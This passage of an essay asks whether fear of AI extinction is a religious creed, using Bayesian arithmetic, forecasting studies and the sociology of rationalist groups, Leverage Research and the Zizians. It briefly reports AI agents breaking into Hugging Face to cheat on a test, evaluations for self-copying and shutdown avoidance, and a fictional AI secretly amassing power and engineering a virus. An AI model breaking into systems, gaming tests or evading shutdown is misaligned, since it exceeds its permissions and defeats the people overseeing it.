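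Briggs later conceded part of the point. Replying to a reader, he said he was still convinced that claims about an AI messiah were very likely wrong. But he added that people raised in cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam might just be using that story to express their hopes and fears about AI, and that nobody should become complacent about AI as a result. Beth Singler made a similar argument in the debate with Croft, saying the issue was how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Croft, who has more reason than most to recognise apocalyptic language, said such language was no excuse for dismissing the risks.

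If religious stories influence how people imagine the danger, they may distort the details. One of Briggs's readers suspected that people prefer the story of a single godlike machine suddenly taking over because it is familiar, and so neglect one in which many AI systems gradually push humans out of the economy. Someone who finds this plausible has a reason to put less weight on sudden takeover and more on gradual loss of control, which could leave their estimate of the total risk unchanged.

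### How large the discount should be

The likeness to religion may still be evidence against the claim, and probability theory can show how strong that evidence would have to be. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you start with a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and you notice that the people warning of it have religious features, such as a prophet, a central text and a call to change one's life. How much this should change your estimate depends on how likely those features would be if the danger were real, compared with how likely they would be if it weren't.

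Say they have a probability of 0.8 if the danger is real, because frightening truths also attract prophets, and 0.9 if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the new estimate is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.89,

or about 9 percent. The discovery has hardly changed anything. Now suppose the features are three times as likely when the danger isn't real, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9. The estimate falls to 0.03 / 0.84, or about 3.6 percent. That is a substantial cut, although few people would board a plane with a 3.6 percent chance of crashing.

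Lowering the estimate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, which is closer to Briggs's position, would require the features to be about 111 times as likely when the danger is unreal as when it is real. Real dangers would then almost never produce prophets and solemn appeals, but concern about nuclear war produced both. Briggs could instead start from a much lower number because he thinks failed prophecies are the right reference class. But he would then have already counted the likeness to religion and couldn't use it again to lower the estimate.

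Counting each resemblance separately can also exaggerate the effect, because the resemblances aren't independent. A movement with a famous leader, for example, will probably have a famous book, because the leader wrote it. If four features were independent, and each had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, together they would reduce the claim's probability from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent.

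People's initial estimates of the risk differ by more than this discount would change them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38 percent. Those estimates differ by a factor of about eight, while the harsher discount in the example changes an estimate by a factor of less than three.

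The real dispute is over the ratio between the two probabilities. To estimate it, a researcher could collect a large sample of past warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out. People who didn't know the outcomes could score each warning for religious features, and the scores of warnings that proved right could then be compared with the scores of those that proved wrong. The sample would have to consist of warnings about lesser disasters, since humans have never gone extinct, and warnings that people acted on would have to be analyzed separately. Alexander thinks that even the simpler job of comparing false alarms with ignored dangers hasn't been done and may be impossible.

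Until someone tries to measure it, the ratio is a matter of judgement, and it probably differs from feature to feature. A call to moral action should count for very little, because almost anyone who warns of a preventable disaster asks people to prevent it. A promise of immortality should count for more, since the people who warned about lead in petrol never made one, but mainly as a reason to doubt the promise rather than the warning.

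Direct evidence about AI can also offset the discount. Suppose a reader accepts the harsher ratio and lowers her estimate to 3.6 percent, then learns that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. If she thinks such an attack is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, her estimate returns to 10 percent.

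## Whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes

If people's fear of AI is a creed, new evidence should hardly change it, however open-minded they say they are. Neil Van Leeuwen's distinction between factual belief and religious credence is detailed enough for us to test this.

### Factual belief and religious credence

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that "belief" covers at least two attitudes, just as "jade" in everyday speech covers two minerals. Factual belief is the plain attitude most people have towards the claim that dogs have noses. Religious credence is a reverent attitude that makes a claim part of the believer's identity.

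People rely on their factual beliefs wherever those beliefs are relevant. Someone who knows facts about Napoleon will use them in an exam or to win a discount at a pizza shop, but someone pretending to be Napoleon stops when the game ends. Van Leeuwen thinks many religious attitudes similarly stop guiding people outside certain settings. In one experiment, the Vezo of Madagascar were more likely to say that a dead person could still see and think after hearing a story about a ritual than after hearing a plain description of a corpse. We can apply the same test to someone who worries about AI by asking whether the worry affects her when she takes out a mortgage as well as when she attends a conference on AI safety.

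People also use factual beliefs when they reason about other things. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you imagine it sinking, because you know that marble sinks. By contrast, the Itza' Maya say that some humans turn into animals, but they don't worry that the meat they are eating might be a person. Someone who expects machines to outdo people at nearly everything within five years should draw conclusions about other things, such as what her children ought to study. If she never does, her belief about AI seems disconnected from the rest of her thinking.

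People tend to lose a factual belief when they see contrary evidence, whether they want to or not. You may think Germany still uses the Deutschmark until you arrive and see euros. Van Leeuwen says religious credences are mostly not vulnerable to evidence in this way. He cites a study of people who left cults. In 71 percent of cases, a conflict of values set off the final stage of doubt, such as when the person discovered that the guru had behaved immorally. We can ask people who worry about AI what evidence would lower their p(doom), and whether any evidence ever has.

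Van Leeuwen lists three further features typical of religious credence. One is that people who act on a credence think their actions are virtuous because the credence guides them. An engineer who spent ten years reinforcing a dam that was sound all along would regret the wasted time. If a campaigner learned that AI had never been dangerous and still thought her ten years of campaigning had been noble, her belief would look more like a credence.

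Beliefs also grow when believers invent details. In a famous sermon, the colonial preacher Jonathan Edwards told his congregation that God was angrier with many of them than with many people already in hell. Nothing in the Bible implies this. Yudkowsky and Soares also invent details in their book, which includes a story about an AI called Sable that secretly gathers money and power and engineers a virus that causes cancer. But according to Konstantinou, they say that only the story's ending is a prediction. So unlike Edwards, they separate what they imagine from what they believe.

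Estimates of AI risk depend on an authority's knowledge of the subject rather than his moral character. A church may dismiss its pastor for having an affair, but a company is unlikely to dismiss a computer consultant for one, because it only needs him to know about computers. If Yudkowsky turned out to have behaved disgracefully, people who had checked his arguments for themselves would have no reason to change their estimates.

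Van Leeuwen treats the two attitudes as clusters of traits, with some cases in between, so someone could respond well to evidence and still defer too much to a leader.

### Levy's objection

Levy (2017), in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, rejects the distinction between religious and factual beliefs. He argues that beliefs about ordinary facts also guide people in some settings and not others, and that supernatural beliefs often guide people in every setting. In his view, whether an idea guides someone depends on how intuitive it seems at the time, which depends on how easily the mind can process it. Physicists, for example, don't use their equations to work out in real time when a falling ball will land.

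Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, replies that the idea that God is watching is easy to understand anywhere, so believers can't be ignoring it so often because it is difficult. One of his examples is a study of Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, who had to choose how much to give to charity. Every shopkeeper who chose while the call to prayer could be heard picked the most generous option, compared with fewer than half of those who chose in the 20 minutes after it ended.

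That is a good reply about God, but Levy's explanation works better for AI, because a superintelligence is harder to picture than a watchful father. Someone who fears extinction while at a conference but forgets about it when making financial decisions may find the idea hard to keep in mind. Similarly, many people put off making a will even though most know they will die.

Using the theory to decide who is religious also has a problem. Van Leeuwen expanded it into a 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises the book for giving no systematic evidence about how many religious people fit the theory. The reviewer contrasts those who fit it with true believers, who have a single picture of the world that includes God's creation. A campaigner who acts on her fear of AI everywhere she goes would resemble these true believers as much as she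 resembles an engineer, so we would learn more from how she responds to contrary evidence.

Asking believers whether they would change their minds is a poor way to find out. Van Leeuwen says that questioning someone's faith tests their identity, which activates their religious credence, so it always seems to be active. He compares this to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on. Podcast interviews about AI doom have the same problem. It is better to look at what people did when their own evidence or arguments undermined their position.

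### What happened after the flood that never came

Van Leeuwen compares doomsday cults with the Y2K problem to show that credences resist evidence. In 1999 many people expected computers to malfunction on 1 January 2000 because of the way databases stored dates. Very little went wrong, and people stopped believing in the danger. But he says a cult's beliefs often survive after its predicted doomsday passes, and he quotes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's remark that refutation seems to deepen commitment.

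Y2K is an awkward example, because programmers had spent years fixing the fault, and anyone who had warned about it could say the warning had worked. The claim about cults is even shakier. Much of its fame comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who studied a group around Dorothy Martin. Martin, who lived near Chicago, said beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Her followers expected flying saucers to rescue them.

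The researchers and their assistants joined the group in secret. According to their account, when no flood came, Martin announced that the group's faith had prevented it, and members who had avoided publicity began to seek it and look for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who had given up a job for the prophecy could ease the discomfort by persuading others that it had been right.

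Thomas Kelly re-examined the case using newly opened archives and concluded in 2025 that the book's central claims were false. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. Afterwards, Martin recanted, the group soon dissolved and the recruiting stopped. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group by fabricating psychic messages and, in Riecken's case, posing as a spiritual authority.

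If Kelly is right, the believers in the most famous example of doubling down actually gave up. Van Leeuwen himself describes another group that gave up, in Papua New Guinea. It performed elaborate rituals to bring back its ancestors and disbanded when they didn't return, though he acknowledges that hunger may have contributed.

Other groups have survived a failed prophecy. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, then on 22 October. Many left after the second disappointment, but some decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of their movement. Since people may either abandon a failed prophecy or reinterpret it, a critic who expects people worried about AI to hold on to their beliefs after a failed prediction needs evidence about that group specifically.

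### People who changed their minds

Yudkowsky's move from welcoming the Singularity to fearing it is the best-known reversal among people who worry about AI. He had already considered extinction in 1998, when he wrote that he didn't know whether Singularities improve mortal races or take them apart for spare atoms. If it came down to "Us or Them", he said, he would side with "Them". He went on to found an institute to build a superintelligence, so he had a lot to lose by changing his mind.

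But he seems to have changed his mind by reconsidering what a superintelligence would do, since there was none to observe. He also kept believing that a superintelligence would decide humanity's fate, much as a convert from one church to another keeps believing in God. And this happened more than twenty years ago, so we can infer little from it about how he would respond to evidence now.

Yudkowsky's present estimate of 99.5 percent would look rigid even if he responded to evidence perfectly. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is three times as likely if AI is safe as if it is deadly. Someone who starts at 25 percent has odds of 1 to 3 that AI is deadly, which become 1 to 9, so her estimate falls to 10 percent. Yudkowsky starts at 199 to 1, which becomes about 66 to 1, so his estimate falls only to 98.5 percent. Critics frustrated by this should ask what justified such a high estimate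 in the first place.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went from being slightly concerned about AI to very concerned after seeing how capable the latest language models were. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new view reflected badly on his life's work, so it is hard to explain as loyalty to a group.

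Clear cases of people lowering their estimates are harder to find, perhaps because people who stop worrying have less reason to give interviews. The best-documented cases are anonymous forecasters in a study.

### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to get the two sides to persuade each other. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

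One possible explanation was that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI.

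The sceptics started by reading a series of essays on AI risk. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and had regular one-to-one video calls with members of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

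| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments or the public were responding to the danger better than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation. One of these participants cut their estimate from 60 percent to 30. Another lowered theirs after learning more about how often animals had died out once humans arrived.

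These participants halved their p(doom) because politicians had started to pay attention, so they were treating it as a forecast that depends partly on what governments do. People don't usually revise a creed for that reason. Most of the changes, however, had little to do with the other side's arguments.

The sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. If failing to be persuaded is a sign of faith, the sceptics showed it too. But both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so neither was simply refusing to listen. People can understand the same argument and give it different weight because they start from different assumptions about the world.

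That seems to have happened here. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Koçak and colleagues found a similar but small difference among podcast guests. Their pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, and their optimistic ones on 5.47. Because those guests rarely disagreed about current facts, learning more about today's AI systems may not change either side's views much.

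The study provides little evidence about the most committed people on either side. It had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them partly because they seemed likely to collaborate well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and much other work on AI risk, recommended many of the concerned participants.

The gap also narrowed considerably when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes. The median sceptic gave 30 percent, which is too high to count as dismissing the danger. The groups still disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

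In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, and the less worried group did so by more. That should make sceptics less confident that dangerous systems are far away. But faster progress may do little to settle the disagreement about extinction, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities wasn't an important source of it.

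### Moving the date

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its dates in both directions. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. By November he put the arrival of artificial general intelligence at "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

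In December the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, after the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete had begun to double roughly every four months.

Kokotajlo's group behaved like forecasters when it changed its dates. It did so before 2027 had begun, moved them earlier as well as later, and cited measurements that other people could check. The changes may remind critics of William Miller's followers, who also changed their date, but the Millerites did so after the old date had passed and only ever had reason to move it later.

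However, these revisions are about when powerful AI will arrive, and a person can revise that date every month without questioning whether such an AI would be dangerous. A later date should sometimes lower a person's estimate of the danger too, because researchers would have more time to learn how to control the goals of AI systems. Someone who adds three years to her timeline but doesn't change her p(doom) should be able to explain why the extra time won't help.

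### What would count against the concern

Yudkowsky and Soares's central prediction would be proved wrong if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people were still alive years later. Nobody can safely run that test, so we have to look for earlier evidence.

Any such evidence has to obey a simple rule of probability. If *E* is something we might observe, then

P(doom) = P(*E*) × P(doom given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(doom given not *E*).

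Someone who expects one result to lower her estimate of the risk must, to be consistent, raise it if that result doesn't appear. Her present estimate should be the average of the two possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone at 25 percent who sees a 20 percent chance of a result that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. Without that result, her estimate must rise to 29.7 percent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

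At least half the participants in each group had a question that was roughly this informative, and they gave their probabilities in advance. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research on giving AI the right goals. The sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. One of the most useful questions for both groups was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had gained dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if evaluators found such abilities, and the concerned group would worry less if they didn't. But the organisers calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair.

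So some people who worry about AI do say what would change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote an essay in 2007 about the rule behind the formula. But his and Soares's views are harder to test than those of the concerned forecasters. They say they can't predict the path to extinction, only that almost every path leads there, so they make few predictions that anyone could check along the way. Konstantinou reports that they also expect AI systems to behave helpfully in training whether or not the systems are safe, so good behaviour there reassures them very little.

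But their view does imply that if the attack on Hugging Face made them more confident, several years of increasingly capable agents working in the world without such an incident should make them less confident. The same applies to sceptics. Those who said in 2023 that they wanted to see evidence of AI seeking power in harmful ways have now seen that attack, and it would be worth asking the same 11 people for new estimates. They could reasonably answer that it wasn't the kind of power-seeking they had in mind, but they should be able to say what kind would have counted.

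Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that trusted peers who changed their minds had learned something important. We would also expect this result if participants wanted to agree with their friends.

### Careers, savings and children

Van Leeuwen argues that great sacrifices, which people often use to judge whether a belief is sincere, can be a sign of religious credence. He would deny that leaves grow on plants to save his life, whereas martyrs have died rather than deny their faith. But the reason for the sacrifice matters. A man who abandons his house because he thinks the dam above it will burst is acting on a factual belief.

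A career in AI safety is hard to interpret because it may bring a salary, friends and admiration as well as a chance to reduce the danger. Resigning from an AI company makes sense if you think the company is endangering everyone, but it also earns praise from people who agree.

How much the belief should affect someone's savings depends on their p(doom). If a woman puts £1,000 into a pension that grows by 4 percent a year, she will have about £2,670 after 25 years. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires, the expected value falls to about £2,400, as if the pension had grown by 3.6 percent a year. She still has almost as much reason to save as someone who never thinks about AI, so a critic shouldn't find it odd that a researcher with a p(doom) of 10 percent pays into a pension. If the woman's p(doom) were 95 percent, the expected value would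 be only about £133, and she would do better to spend the £1,000 now.

Having children is an even weaker test. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, and people had them anyway. Parents may also think that a short happy life is better than none. Many people who decide against having children would have made the same choice if they weren't worried about AI.

Yudkowsky does draw practical conclusions from his estimate of 99.5 percent. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for advice for young people, Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long life and not to put their happiness into the future. That advice is consistent with his estimate, but he gave it in an interview about AI doom, where Van Leeuwen would expect even a religious belief to be active.

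Yudkowsky also made a small bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by then. Paying Yudkowsky first makes sense because he couldn't collect his winnings after extinction. But the terms amount to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, which someone might accept without believing that AI will end the world, and Yudkowsky warned at the time that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

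Private decisions about large sums, such as pension contributions, would be better evidence because few people make them to impress their friends. A researcher could compare people's pension contributions with their stated p(doom), allowing for age and income.

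## Whether the community works like a religious movement

A person can treat AI risk as a forecast and still belong to a group that operates like a church. Finding out whether people who worry about AI belong to such groups requires looking at what they do together, and sociologists of religion have a scale for this.

### Audiences, clients and movements

The American sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge sorted cults by how much they organise their followers' lives. They didn't use "cult" as an insult. In *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, Pitchford, Bader and Stark define a church as a religious organisation that supports the norms of its society, a sect as a deviant one with traditional beliefs, and a cult as a deviant one with new beliefs. By this definition, Catholicism is a cult when missionaries bring it to a non-Christian country.

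An audience cult has almost no organisation. The encyclopedia entry *Cults and Sects* gives the example of people who follow a popular author or lecturer. In a client cult, organised providers sell or give a service to people who are only loosely connected to one another. A cult movement tries to meet all its members' spiritual needs, according to *New Religious Movements* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, though some movements demand much more time and energy than others.

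Stark and Bainbridge also rated groups by their tension with the surrounding society. Tension is high when members live by different norms, dislike outsiders and are disliked by them, and mix mainly with one another. *Sectarian Tension* (1980) showed that several different measures of tension put American Christian denominations in roughly the order most people would expect.

Stark and Bainbridge counted only groups with supernatural assumptions as religions, so most people who worry about AI wouldn't qualify as religious. We can still use the scale, because a group can make heavy demands on its members without supernatural beliefs.

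### Where the groups fall on the scale

The Bay Area rationalists include people at every level of involvement. Most readers of LessWrong are an audience. People who attend a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, are clients. The people in and around Berkeley who share houses, employers and friends come closest to a movement, although no single organisation tries to meet all their needs. Many new religions also have a small committed core and a much larger group of loosely affiliated people.

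Effective altruism mostly serves clients, who come to it for career advice or charity recommendations. Some of them pledge to give away a tenth of their income, which resembles a tithe, except that they choose the charities.

The safety staff at AI laboratories have well-paid, respectable jobs. Many also belong to one of the other circles, so any religious features they show may come from their friends rather than their work. Campaign groups are hostile to the AI companies, but they want to win over the public and would fail if they cut themselves off from the public.

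| Group | Closest level | Tension with society | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area rationalists | Audience for most, movement for the core | Low for readers, moderate for the core | None on readers, much of a social life for the core |
| Effective altruism | Client | Low to moderate | A tenth of income for those who pledge, sometimes a career |
| Laboratory safety staff | None, since they are employees | Low | A job |
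| Campaign groups | None, since they are political | Hostile to AI companies, otherwise low | Time, and for a few the risk of arrest |

These are rough judgements rather than measurements, but they show why a single verdict on "the AI safety community" would be wrong about most of its members.

### Rituals, houses and friends

The rationalists' best-known ritual is the Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering that Raymond Arnold started in New York in 2011. People sing together and listen to speeches, some about death and the survival of humanity, as the room goes dark and then light again. Some rationalists also observe Petrov Day, which honours the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

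These events are relevant to Durkheim's theory of religion because they unite people around a shared moral concern. But nobody worships anything at them, and someone who attended both every year would spend less time on ritual than a Christian who goes to church once a month.

Pitchford and colleagues complain that researchers describe which rituals a group performs but not how people perform them. Stark and John Lofland, while studying the Unification Church, noticed two men looking around and grinning at each other during prayers while everyone else kept their eyes shut. A fieldworker at a Solstice could likewise count how many people sing, how many look moved and how many came for the party afterwards.

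Friendship probably matters more than ritual. Members of a congregation become more confident in their beliefs when they spend time with confident believers. In a survey of churchgoers in northern California, about half of those in churches with fewer than 50 members said that four or five of their five closest friends belonged to the same church. In churches with more than 400 members, 15 percent said so.

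Small groups are tighter partly because they contain fewer pairs of people. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for a house of ten people, 1,225 for a congregation of 50 and 79,800 for one of 400. Everyone in the house can know everyone else well. If most of them think AI will probably kill everyone, a newcomer will hear that view at home from people she likes and may never meet a well-informed person who disagrees.

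Living and socializing with people who share the concern would explain why some people's confidence is higher than the evidence warrants, though the same could happen to AI enthusiasts who live together. Researchers could ask people in AI safety how many of their five closest friends work in the field and check whether those with more such friends give a higher p(doom). A correlation wouldn't show that the friendships raised the estimates, since worried people also seek each other out.

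### Leaders and dissent

The Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of blog posts on how to reason, are the closest thing the rationalists have to a founding text. For a 2025 article in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups near the community. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from efforts to organise the community, from its first group house to the conference centre it uses today. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

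In many religious movements, leaders claim revelations that nobody else may question, and some control their followers' private lives. Leaders of the Unification Church, for example, have chosen members' spouses. Yudkowsky's influence, by contrast, depends on people finding his arguments convincing, or at least thinking they do.

However, people can defer to a leader who doesn't ask them to. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed, said rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." She thinks this starts with a distrust of mainstream experts. If someone concludes that society is wrong about AI but can't work out the right answer alone, they may look for a person who seems to have it. Brennan sees the same habit in effective altruism, where less experienced members defer to more experienced ones, though members have widely criticised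 this deference.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. He said the rationality community obviously has one of them, strong beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society. But any group that is right about something before everyone else also has this trait. How a group treats members who disagree is more informative.

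The evidence on this question is fairly favorable to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, has paid for arguments against its own views, which few churches do. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI, and one of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI soon.

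Prizes can also limit the range of disagreement, because the funder chooses the question and the judges. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a broader criticism along these lines in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another and hold together a community that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

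The study describes the field when it was younger and smaller than it is today. Cancer research also has its own conferences, grants and prizes, so it matters more whether people outside the network can get their ideas considered. A cancer researcher can apply to many funders and test her treatment on patients. In 2024 an AI safety researcher had fewer funders and no superintelligence to test her ideas on, so the opinions of a few people had more influence.

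### Money and the cost of leaving

Pitchford and colleagues warn that a movement with a few wealthy patrons may make compromises to keep them, and may go broke if they withdraw. Effective altruism lost one of its biggest sources of money within days when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Concern about AI persisted, which suggests that it didn't depend on one donor, though other donors remained.

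How hard it is to leave a group is a better sign of control than how hard it is to join. The Morrisites, an offshoot of the Mormons, lost few members despite many failed prophecies. Many members had recently emigrated from Europe and knew nobody outside the group. The group kept the property of people who left and often threatened to kill them. The Amish shun people who leave, even if this separates them from their families.

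Someone who only reads LessWrong can leave by no longer reading it, but someone whose landlord, employer, therapist and partner all belong to the community could lose a great deal by changing her mind, even if nobody intends to punish her. Her situation resembles that of the Morrisites who knew no one outside their group, but not that of the Morrisites who received death threats.

One of the clearest financial penalties for leaving came from a company, OpenAI. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who feared AI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left and refused to sign because he was willing to give up a large sum to speak freely. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists reported it.

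### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, which the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011, shows how hard it can become to leave a group, even if nobody planned it that way. According to Asterisk, researchers lived together, mostly socialised and dated within the group, and relied on it for meals, transport and handling their post. Leverage also helped them with mental health crises caused by its own psychological methods. Some researchers felt helpless in the wider world after they left.

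Leverage wanted a complete theory of psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was supposed to explain how people's goals and beliefs fit together, and researchers drew charts of one another's minds to find the source of their problems. They also practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then stating what they really believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and then end the relationship.

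When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but over time many began to take the occult literally. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

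By the end, parts of Leverage fit the description of a cult movement better than anything else in the community, and they also had supernatural beliefs. But people who were there say it had no single villain. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself have panic attacks from undergoing the same treatment. Some research groups stayed fairly normal throughout, including one that developed a cryptocurrency. The groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the others.

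### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, whom authorities call the group's apparent leader. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. They had fallen out with the rationalists years before the killings. In November 2019, LaSota and others blockaded a retreat for alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality. Rationalists later put up a website to warn people about the group.

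Investigators link the group to six deaths. One member died in 2022 during an attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord. On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home. Lind was killed in January 2025, and three days later Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member named Felix Bauckholt died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont.

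The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven members were in jail in three states and that none of their cases had gone to trial. These were the main developments after that:

- **Pennsylvania:** In June prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with the first-degree murder of her parents. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, notes that she had denied any involvement in a letter to the media.
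- **Vermont:** Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers have questioned the accuracy of the police accounts, as Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reported in July. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, describes a hearing on 28 September, the first in over a year, at which the judge set the next one for 23 November.
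- **Maryland:** LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. She, Zajko and Daniel Blank also face state charges over trespassing, guns and drugs, and the court postponed that trial from February to June.

In California, two members were awaiting trial in January over the 2022 attack on Lind, and Maximilian Snyder faced a charge of murdering him.

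Explanations of the group's motives therefore depend on what members wrote and what acquaintances say. Brennan is convinced that the violence came from an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which members should always escalate when threatened. People may avoid threatening those who are certain to retaliate, but only if they know this about them, and a police officer who stops a car doesn't know what theory the driver accepts.

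The Zizians were interested in decision theory partly because researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and elsewhere had studied it in connection with AI. But members are accused of killing a landlord, a retirement-age couple and a border agent, none of whom worked on AI. The case is better evidence about the danger of acting on strange theories than about the fear of extinction.

It also shows a limit of Stark and Bainbridge's scale. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest except through her blog, which would make him part of an audience. If the charge against him is true, low organisation and weak social ties did not guarantee safety.

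### Why such groups formed there

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have harmed nobody. Brennan traces these groups to an implicit promise in the Sequences that readers can learn an art of better thinking, use it to solve their problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. This promise attracts some people who want a trustworthy authority to perfect them and give them a part in saving the world. They are disappointed to find ordinary people with no secret techniques, and a smaller group may then offer them what the larger community could not.

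Many of those who ended up in the worst groups were poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, so they had nowhere else to go. But vulnerability alone doesn't explain what happened to them. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he thought the future of the universe depended on whether he got out of bed to learn programming. He learned, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity. His belief in the cause was as grand as anyone's at Leverage, but his housemates steered him towards skills he could use anywhere.

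Brennan also blames two habits that rationalists admire. One is taking ideas seriously, which means acting on everything a belief implies. The other is "agency", a willingness to break convention in pursuit of a goal. Brennan credits both habits with the community's early warnings about covid and AI. But many people have already tried ordinary behaviour, whereas a person who replaces it with her own theory is relying on that theory being right.

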